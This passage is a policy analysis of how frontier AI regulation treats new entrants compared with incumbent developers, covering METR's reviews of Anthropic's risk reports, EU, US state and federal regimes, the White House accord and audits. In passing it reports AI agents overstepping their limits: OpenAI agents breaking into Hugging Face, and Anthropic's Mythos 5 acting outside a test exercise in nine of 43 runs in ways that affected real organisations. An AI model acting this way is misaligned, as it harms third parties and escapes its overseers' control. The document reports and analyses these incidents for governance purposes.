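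METR published its assessments of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks apart, so a supervisor that inspected everything might finish reviewing one model just as its successor arrived. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. A supervisor with few staff has to choose what to check, and it is tempting to check unfamiliar firms and approve familiar ones without checking. The FSA similarly relied on HBOS's managers to confirm that they had solved a problem.

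Supervisors could instead choose which claims to check by how important each claim is. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a case about cyber misuse. They found this difficult, which is a reason not to take figures like 98% and 90% literally, but the attempt helped improve the case. They also proposed a way for developers to rank objections so they investigate the most important first. A supervisor that ranked its own checks this way would inspect the same claims whoever had made them, although it would still need the staff to do so.

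### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good place to check whether familiarity makes a reviewer lenient. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued from this that METR was not meaningfully independent, and added that it had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

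In October 2026 three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as "relatively lightweight" because they had only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

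The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Closer access to an incumbent therefore made them more critical. The public could not see the examples, so it could not judge whether that criticism was fair or too mild.

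An earlier review followed a similar pattern. In February Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little, because it was small and its questions were too coarse and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

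In both reviews, METR told a developer it knew well that its case was inadequate, so reputation did not replace evidence. But the second case held up because of outside evidence, and an established developer has more of that. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months, and outsiders would probably have noticed if it could automate whole fields of research. A newcomer with an equally weak survey and few customers would have little other evidence. If a regime required approval before release, no developer would have this kind of evidence about a new model, though an incumbent could still cite its previous one.

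METR got much more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One question was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic gave a speed-up of less than two times, but in the private one it conceded that more than two was "plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

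Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is secret. Anthropic removed it because it could help other developers speed up, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That may be a good reason, and METR could at least check what the public could not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full and redacted versions of that report and judged the redactions justified. But this kind of secrecy particularly hurts entrants, because they cannot see what a persuasive case looks like.

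*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects to reviews that give only a verdict. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so evaluators should focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders would then have to trust METR's honesty but not its judgement. A developer with no ties to METR could see whether it had treated a better-known rival more gently.

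The reviews cannot show how METR would have treated a newcomer with the same report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies, and the four that took part were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Researchers could test for bias by hiding the developer's name, but this would be hard when a safety case argues from the company's earlier models. They would have to remove that argument or invent an equivalent record for a fictional newcomer, and either change would alter the evidence as well as the name.

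### When familiarity counts against a developer

In 2026 reviewers knew OpenAI as well as they knew any developer, and much of what they learned was bad. That summer hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late September Last Week in AI (2026), a newsletter, reported that OpenAI had disclosed nine cases of misalignment. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A supervisor who had read them all would have firmer beliefs about OpenAI than about a start-up, and those beliefs would quite possibly be less favourable.

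The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also caught a well-known developer's model misbehaving. It gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If the institute had run a less familiar developer's model only five times, it could easily have missed the same fault. All five runs would have gone well about 31% of the time if each had a 9-in-43 chance of going wrong.

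A clean record may therefore mean only that nobody has looked hard, or that the developer has been lucky. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. If supervisors simply count incidents, they penalise developers that search for problems and publish them, and few newcomers could afford to search 481 million transcripts.

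A developer's explanation of an incident is also useful evidence, but a supervisor needs the underlying record to judge it. Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei accepted the company could have handled this better. A supervisor inclined to trust Anthropic might have accepted the first explanation. The supervisor would probably have asked an unknown company more questions about the same explanation, though it might have been just as true.

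### Drug-style approval for AI

Carpenter, whose model explains why a neutral regulator may favour firms it knows, has also considered approval regulation for frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell gave several reasons why a simple copy of drug regulation would fit badly. The product to be approved is hard to define. Some possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to give them a sensible probability. Harms may also spread beyond a model's users, and many companies and users share responsibility for what it does. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could ease some of these problems.

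Two of these difficulties would probably give trust a larger role than it has in drug review. A drug stays chemically the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or alter its safeguards. A supervisor must then rely on the developer to report changes that its safety case did not cover.

When harms are poorly understood, tests may provide little evidence about the worst outcomes, so the supervisor's opinion of the firm carries more weight than it would after a drug trial.

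*Certified Safe (2024)* argues that governments should seriously consider an approval regime for frontier AI. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Most of those devices have a narrow purpose, such as finding signs of disease in a scan, so reviewers know which results to measure. The comparison with medical devices fits a model with one stated use better than a general-purpose model that millions of people will use in ways its developer cannot list.

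### Reusing an earlier assessment

Reviewers would save a great deal of work if they did not have to assess every model from scratch. Anthropic, for example, argued in its 2025 pilot report that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also cover future models within stated limits. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice includes a formal version of this idea.

Under the code, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences, on suitable tests of the relevant abilities. The developer must also have no good reason to expect new ways for harm to occur, or to think that changes in the model's design or safeguards have increased the risk. The developer is then excused from some of the usual work, including having independent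 outside evaluators test the model for that risk.

A model that has already been through the code's full assessment can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code presumes that a developer knows this about its own models. It does not require the reference to be the developer's own model, so an entrant may use another developer's if it has this information.

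In practice, comparing a new model with an existing one is much easier for an incumbent. Suppose an established developer wants to release a cheaper, slightly weaker version of last year's model. It has the old model, the test results and the training records, so it can compare the two. A start-up with an equally capable model may have access to its rival's model only as a paying customer. It could test how well that model answers questions, but it could not see how the rival trained it or which safeguards surround it. A model with published weights would be a better reference, though weights alone do not reveal the training data or how the original developer monitors use.

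This advantage comes from owning the model used for comparison. It does not depend on trust in the incumbent's name, since the developer has to show that the two models are similar. The advantage disappears at the frontier, because a model that is clearly more capable than every reference model needs the full assessment whoever made it.

Older safety-case regimes deal with new operators in different ways. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts its case. A 2013 European directive also required licensing authorities to take account of what they knew about an applicant's safety and environmental performance. A company's record can therefore count openly for or against it, and an applicant without one has to rely more on its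 plans and the experience of its staff.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can assess a reactor design separately from its operator, before anyone has chosen a site. A company that wants to build the reactor must then show that it is fit to hold a licence. Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, received its licence in 2024 for a design copied from Hinkley Point C, which the regulator had already examined, so the new company could concentrate on proving its own organisation. But the regulator already knew EDF, the French group building Hinkley Point C, from which the company grew. Only those two new power stations had received licences since the 1980s, too few to show whether an independent newcomer would have waited longer.

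A start-up that licensed an already assessed AI model could make a similar argument. It would cite the existing assessment for what the model can do, and would have to prove only its own security, monitoring and incident handling. But the original developer would have to share the assessment, including the confidential parts, and has little reason to do that for a competitor.

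## Which developers frontier AI laws and agreements burden

An entrant has to persuade a reviewer only if a law or agreement gives the reviewer a say. In early December 2026, no general law in the United States, the European Union or Britain required a developer to get official approval before releasing a frontier model. Existing laws mostly require developers to document how they manage serious risks. They differ in which developers they cover and in whether an official can reject the documentation.

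### Where the thresholds lie

Most of these laws cover developers based on how much computing power they use to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, count fine-tuning as well as the original training.

California reserves its main duties for "large frontier developers" (with annual revenue above $500 million), as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. New York's legislature first defined a large developer by computing power. An amendment later replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

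The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. The Act's basic duties apply to models trained with more than 10²³ operations, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

| Regime | Computing power used in training | Size of company | When it applies |
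|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Main duties above $500m in revenue | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Main duties above $500m in revenue | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Broadly follows California | Broadly follows California | In stages, January 2027 and January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Over 10²³ | No threshold | Since August 2025 |
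| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Over 10²⁵ | No threshold | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| US federal model review | Unpublished | Unpublished | Voluntary |
| White House accord | No threshold | Six signatories | Voluntary, with deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| British model testing | No threshold | No threshold | Voluntary |

Estimating the cost of training shows which companies can reach each threshold. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Training with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and with 10²³ about $140,000. A start-up that has raised $50 million could therefore afford to train a model that triggers the EU's heaviest duties, but not one large enough for California's law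 to apply.

Fixed thresholds also reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $14 million model would cost $3.5 million after four. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also warned that its threshold could capture routine development while missing smaller models with worrying capabilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The European Commission can change the EU's thresholds itself. In California, a state department recommends changes each year, but the legislature has to make them.

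### What officials can reject

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. According to the official digest published by CalMatters, a large developer must write, implement and publish a framework. The law does not require the developer to keep catastrophic risks below a set level. The state attorney general can sue a developer that publishes no framework, makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own commitments, but no official approves the framework in advance. This leaves little room for a supervisor's opinion of the firm to affect the result.

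Smaller frontier developers still have some obligations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its model that covers, for example, the model's intended uses and restrictions. This requirement is fairly specific and needs little interpretation.

New York's version gives officials more discretion. The New York State Senate's text imposes a similar duty to publish and follow a framework, but also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's supervisor of banks and insurers. The amended act gives the department broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could write specific requirements that a newcomer can read,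 or write broad ones and explain them in meetings with the developers it knows.

Large developers will have to file disclosure statements with the new office and pay for its running costs, according to a bill summary on BillTrack50. The office may oversee only a handful of companies, so it could soon know each of them well. If another company's revenue passes $500 million in 2030, the office would already have overseen the others for three years.

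The fines are small for firms of this size. Morrison Foerster reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and $3 million is 0.6% of $500 million in revenue. A late entrant could survive misreading the law once, though bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers' compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. An audit might help a newcomer, because the auditor can vouch for the company to people who have never dealt with it. But auditors also learn about their clients over time, and may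 need longer to examine a new one.

The law firm also argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers operate everywhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Similarity among state laws helps entrants in one respect, because a start-up can write one framework for several states.

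The EU gives its supervisor far more discretion. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can ask for information, evaluate a model and require changes, and the Commission can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Act requires developers to "mitigate" systemic risks but sets no limit on how much risk may remain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Below €500 million in revenue, the maximum stays at €15 million, which is 30% of revenue for a company with €50 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small firm is unlikely to pay the maximum, but its lawyers will still warn it about the figure.

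Britain has relied on voluntary arrangements. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' agreement, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and cannot block a release. In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it had published no bill by the end of 2025. Newcomers can therefore release models that the institute has never tested. They also have no automatic right to a test, so they may have no government result to show cautious customers.

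### What "increased trust" buys in Europe

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers who adhere to the code "benefit from increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders" because they are transparent about what they do.

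Because of this trust, the AI Office focuses on whether companies that follow the code continue to do so. Other companies have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the code's. They may also get more requests for information and for access to test their models. The European Commission explains that the AI Office will know less about how these companies comply and will typically need more detail.

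That reasoning resembles Carpenter's, in which a regulator asks for more evidence when it knows less. But a company can earn the Commission's trust by signing a form, whereas the FSA's "regulatory dividend" depended on what supervisors thought of a firm's managers. Any current or future provider may sign at any time, so a start-up can claim the same treatment as Google from its first day.

A large company can also lose favourable treatment by not signing the Commission's AI code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories, along with Mistral AI and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Meta had announced that it would not sign. Under the Commission's stated policy, Meta could expect more questions than Aleph Alpha, despite being far larger and better known. It is not clear whether Meta has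 received more. A count of the AI Office's requests to signatories and non-signatories, adjusted for how capable their models are, would settle this.

Signing the code is less useful to a company with an unusual approach to safety. The code reflects policies that leading laboratories had already adopted, so an established laboratory may have to change little. A start-up with a different but equally good method can either add the code's measures to its own, which costs money, or not sign and justify its method to the AI Office.

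Timing also favours the first signatories. In 2025 the European Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and to work with them. Its reason was that the code had only recently been published, so a company that signs in 2028 cannot count on the same treatment. The Commission says signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code coherently. Its members can learn what the office expects before anyone writes it down. Publishing the taskforce's conclusions would share much of that knowledge with later entrants.

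The EU makes some allowance for size. The AI Act requires the reporting commitments in codes of practice to reflect differences in participants' size and capacity. The code invites small and medium-sized signatories to ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. The EU usually defines such companies as those with fewer than 250 staff and either low revenue or a small balance sheet, so a laboratory with 100 staff and no sales can qualify even if investors have given it billions. The code also lets signatories compare a new model with one already assessed, but this helps newcomers less because few have a suitable model of their own.

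### A federal review that outsiders cannot read

The American government began by making separate agreements with developers. In May 2026 it agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Elon Musk had founded xAI only three years earlier, so a new company could get access to the government quickly, but few founders have his money or political connections.

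In June President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system in which developers give the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days. Skadden noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that this could become the foundation for more substantial oversight. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the system covers, using benchmarks that may be classified.

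Officials presented the finished framework to leading companies in August but did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended. The framework apparently covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that posed national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. The list of "trusted partners" who would get early access to the most powerful models was also secret.

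This arrangement gives insiders an advantage that other companies cannot overcome by reading the law. Companies at the briefing could ask what "state-of-the-art" meant, while others could not tell whether their next model was covered, what the reviewers would want, or how to become a trusted partner. The scheme is voluntary, so it cannot legally keep anyone out of the market, but customers may prefer a model that the government has reviewed.

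The 30-day wait may also hurt an entrant more, because the entrant may have no earlier model to sell in the meantime. But the reported conditions could hurt incumbents too. Nolan says that a developer's staff might have only limited access to their own model during the review, which would seriously inconvenience a laboratory that uses its newest model for research.

A Senate proposal would give officials much more power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a broad standard, and blocking a release resembles refusing to approve a drug. If Congress passed a similar law, Carpenter's model would apply to it more directly than to any existing AI law.

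### Six companies and a White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties.

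AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the accord has fewer than 400 words and four substantive points. The accord calls for "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and for companies to ensure that their models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". Each company also promises to work with an independent external auditor and to form a board committee to review the auditor's findings.

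After a meeting with the administration's AI task force in December, the companies accepted dates for these steps. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the full list:

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety monitoring team inside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce which technical safety controls it will adopt, and when | End of December 2026 |
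| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Have independent directors meet to review compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The January standards are "internal", so each company apparently writes its own. The task force has set a deadline for them, but no public body has to approve their contents. Each company also chooses the auditor that will judge whether its controls work. Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord therefore gives developers more discretion than it gives any supervisor.

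An incumbent also wrote much of the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the idea and circulated the draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, and two people told Politico that he and administration officials had helped shape the text. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to".

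The accord's four points, as the press reported them, do not include a procedure for joining, so it is unclear how a seventh company could do so. A start-up could hire an auditor and set up the same committee, but it would probably have to ask the task force to recognise it as a participant. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch at which the companies agreed the accord but did not sign it, so not signing does not mean that a company is small or distrusted. Not signing has also had no legal consequences so far.

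That could change, since the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress starts from the six companies' internal standards, later entrants may have to follow methods designed for firms with thousands of staff. Audits could also become a bottleneck. If ten auditors can do this work and each can take one client a year, the six companies would leave four for everyone else, and a newcomer may have to wait or pay more. Proposals for licensed private verifiers are meant to increase the supply.

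Agreements among competitors also carry legal risks. Eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit was not about the accord, and an allegation does not show that the companies agreed on anything. But rivals who set common safety standards together can be accused of restricting competition, which is one reason to have a public body write them.

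### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the threshold for individual models and decide coverage by the size of the developer. One trigger they suggest is annual spending on AI research and development, for example $1 billion. They argue this partly because training computation is a weak measure of risk. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer when answering, without a larger training run. Many risks also come from how a company operates as a whole, including how it protects model weights and uses unreleased models.

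A spending trigger would spare most small developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan intend. It would also cover some companies that a revenue threshold misses, such as a lab that spends $3 billion a year on research but sells nothing, which would not count as large under California's law. Although revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford compliance, it poorly reflects how dangerous the company's models are.

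The main difficulty with a spending threshold is that cheaper methods can spread. If a company spending $200 million can match what the leaders did two years earlier, a $1 billion threshold exempts its model even if the model is still dangerous. Legislators could add a separate test for dangerous capabilities, but this would bring back some of the uncertainty that Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid.

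Regulating a company as a whole could also make the supervisor's familiarity with it matter more. An official who only checks whether a model passed a test can ignore who made it, but one who has to assess a company's security, management and research practices will form a view of its staff, as bank supervisors do. This risk is small if the law only requires companies to publish frameworks, and larger if the supervisor can rule that a company's overall management is inadequate.

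### Four developers under the same rules

The following table applies three kinds of trigger to four hypothetical developers. It assumes that New York's law is in force and that no developer belongs to a larger group.

| Developer | Training operations | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | California and New York | EU systemic-risk duties | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
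| Start-up | 10²⁴ | $20m | $50m | None | No | No |
| Open-weight developer | 5 × 10²⁵ | $30m | $150m | None | Yes | No |
| Late entrant | 3 × 10²⁶ | $400m | $3bn | Lighter duties | Yes | Yes |
| Established laboratory | 10²⁷ | $20bn | $15bn | Full duties | Yes | Yes |

These laws place few direct burdens on the start-up. If it offers its model in Europe, it must meet the EU's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. If it builds products on another company's model, the state laws generally don't apply to it, because a frontier developer must itself have used enough computing power to meet the threshold. Any harm would more likely come from customers who insist on a government-approved model.

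The burden on the open-weight developer, which lets anyone download its model, depends heavily on the jurisdiction. The EU normally excuses open-source developers from some documentation, but not when a model poses systemic risk. The developer in the table, with $30 million in revenue, could therefore face the EU's full duties. It would also find some of those duties harder to meet, because it cannot monitor or switch off copies that people run on their own machines. This lack of control may justify stricter review, but it would do so even for a company that the AI Office knew and trusted.

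In the United States, open-weight developers have the opposite worry. Nolan reports that the federal review seemed to leave their models out. Some observers thought this would help companies trying to catch up, while others feared that customers would choose "government-approved" closed models instead. Both could happen, because a developer left out of the review saves a month but could lose customers, such as banks or hospitals, that want reassurance.

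The late entrant's position changes most. Suppose its revenue is $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027. California's test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so the company becomes a large developer in January 2028, the same month Illinois's audit duty begins. It has a year to prepare, and its compliance costs are likely to be small compared with its $3 billion research budget. Dealing with the New York office and finding an auditor would be harder, since it would be doing both for the first time while its rivals have done them before.

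A large technology company would reach the revenue threshold sooner, because California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. A new AI subsidiary of a company with $100 billion in sales has the full duties from its first frontier model.

Established laboratories have the most duties but can meet them most easily, because they have probably already written a framework and can spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales. However, they also have more to lose from publishing the framework. If a laboratory promises to test every model for a particular danger and then skips a test, the attorney general can cite that promise against it.

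### The argument over capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for firms with revenue below $500 million and had proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

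Amodei's answer is strong for start-ups that use Claude, but less so for those that might replace it. Anthropic gains when more companies build on its model, but it could still benefit from rules that delay a rival laboratory. The text of SB 53 is more reliable evidence than either side's account of motives. The law puts its heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic and requires only a few disclosures from smaller frontier developers. A company trying to use the law to keep out rivals would have little reason to ask for that exemption, although rivals lose it at about the size where they become serious competitors.

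Developers influence the details of these laws. Illinois legislators changed their bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, according to the Daily Herald. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. These clarifications help new developers as well as established ones. The amendments would be more worrying if only firms that already worked for the large laboratories qualified as auditors.

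OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that the blueprint's most important requirements, including risk evaluations and third-party audits, depended on prerequisites it did not state. Whoever sets those prerequisites will decide how hard it is for an entrant to comply with the law, which people debating the main requirements can easily overlook.

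People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticised the secret federal review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, said that "if only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work". Nolan quotes both, as well as Representative Lori Trahan, who wants to put oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Their complaint about secrecy is more persuasive than Thierer's claim that the scheme amounts to licensing, because a developer can still release a model without taking part.

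Supporters of the state laws reply that disclosure is a cautious first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that mandatory transparency is the right starting point. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes disclosure as a way to build the information that future policy will need. Later rules could still be unfair to entrants, since established laboratories will supply most of the information behind them.

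New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected to the first version of the RAISE Act partly because it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's account of her memorandum. She was objecting to interpretive risk, and her objection led to a narrower law. But the amended version also gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so some of the uncertainty has moved from the statute to the rules the department may write.

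### Evidence about entry so far

Nobody can yet measure how most of these regimes affect market entry. California's law has applied for less than a year, New York's main duties have not begun, and the accord's first deadline has not passed. Sacks made the accusation about start-ups before SB 53 took effect. Smaller laboratories' fears about the federal review and Amodei's assurance that start-ups would be protected are also predictions, and both come from parties with an interest in the outcome.

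There is a little more evidence from the EU. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code within weeks of its publication, so smaller developers were able to join. Their signatures do not show what joining cost them, or how many start-ups avoided training a larger model because of the rules. Companies also signed because they wanted predictable enforcement, so signing does not necessarily mean they found the code easy to follow.

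Researchers could look for developers that stay just below a threshold. If many European companies trained models with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations and very few with slightly more, the duties would probably be discouraging them from training larger models. A similar cluster just below $500 million in revenue would be weaker evidence, because few companies are near that figure and they seldom turn away sales to avoid publishing a framework.

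A gap at the threshold would show that the duties were a burden, but not that supervisors trusted incumbents more. To test for that trust, researchers would need to follow companies after they cross the threshold. They could compare how many questions the AI Office asks about a newcomer's first systemic-risk model and about an incumbent's model of similar ability, when both companies have signed the code. If the newcomer gets many more questions and they seldom reveal a problem, familiarity is probably affecting enforcement. The comparison would be harder in California, where no official approves frameworks and there may be few decisions to compare.

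## Remedies for new entrants

A new developer cannot wait for researchers to find out whether supervisors ask it more questions than its rivals. It can make some of those questions unnecessary on its own, for example by hiring an auditor or running its model on servers that a supervisor has already examined. Other remedies require supervisors to change how they work, and a few require a new law. None requires a government to replace principles with a detailed rulebook.

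### Borrowing a trusted operator

A start-up that rents servers from a large cloud company may not have to prove every part of its security. If the supervisor has already assessed the host's buildings, access controls and monitoring, the start-up can cite that assessment and concentrate on its model, staff and customers. This weakens the third premise, because the supervisor's firm beliefs about an incumbent also support part of an entrant's case.

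British finance has a much larger version of this arrangement. A firm can sell regulated services as the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm, its principal, which takes responsibility for what the representative does. According to Baxter's *Treasury consults on AR regime adding further FCA and FOS permissions*, about 34,000 representatives work under 2,400 principals, an average of 14 each. The government became concerned about weak oversight and harm to consumers.

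A bill before Parliament would tighten the system by requiring principals to get specific permission before taking on representatives, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Services and Markets Bill*. It would also let customers take complaints about representatives to the financial ombudsman and extend the rules that hold individual managers to account to cover representatives, according to Linklaters' *Parliament introduces new bill to reform parts of UK financial services regulation*. An AI supervisor that lets one company vouch for another would need similar safeguards, starting with proof that the host checks what its customers do.

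The start-up also becomes dependent on its host. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computing and develop their own models, so the start-up may be paying a competitor. If the host ends the contract, the start-up loses its servers and part of its safety case. If the start-up goes three years without a theft, the supervisor may credit the host, which leaves the start-up nearly as unfamiliar to the supervisor as before. A careful start-up would negotiate a long notice period and keep its own copies of the security logs, with the right to show them to a supervisor.

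A small company probably protects its model better on a large host's servers than on its own. But if ten developers share one host, a single flaw could expose all ten models.

### Independent auditors

Audits weaken the second premise by giving supervisors evidence about companies they have never dealt with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that private auditors check developers' safety and security claims using confidential material such as training records, governance documents and staff interviews.

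Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally, and recommend that the companies closest to the state of the art move to the second soon. A new laboratory could partly make up for its lack of a track record by paying for a second-level audit, even if its rivals settled for the first.

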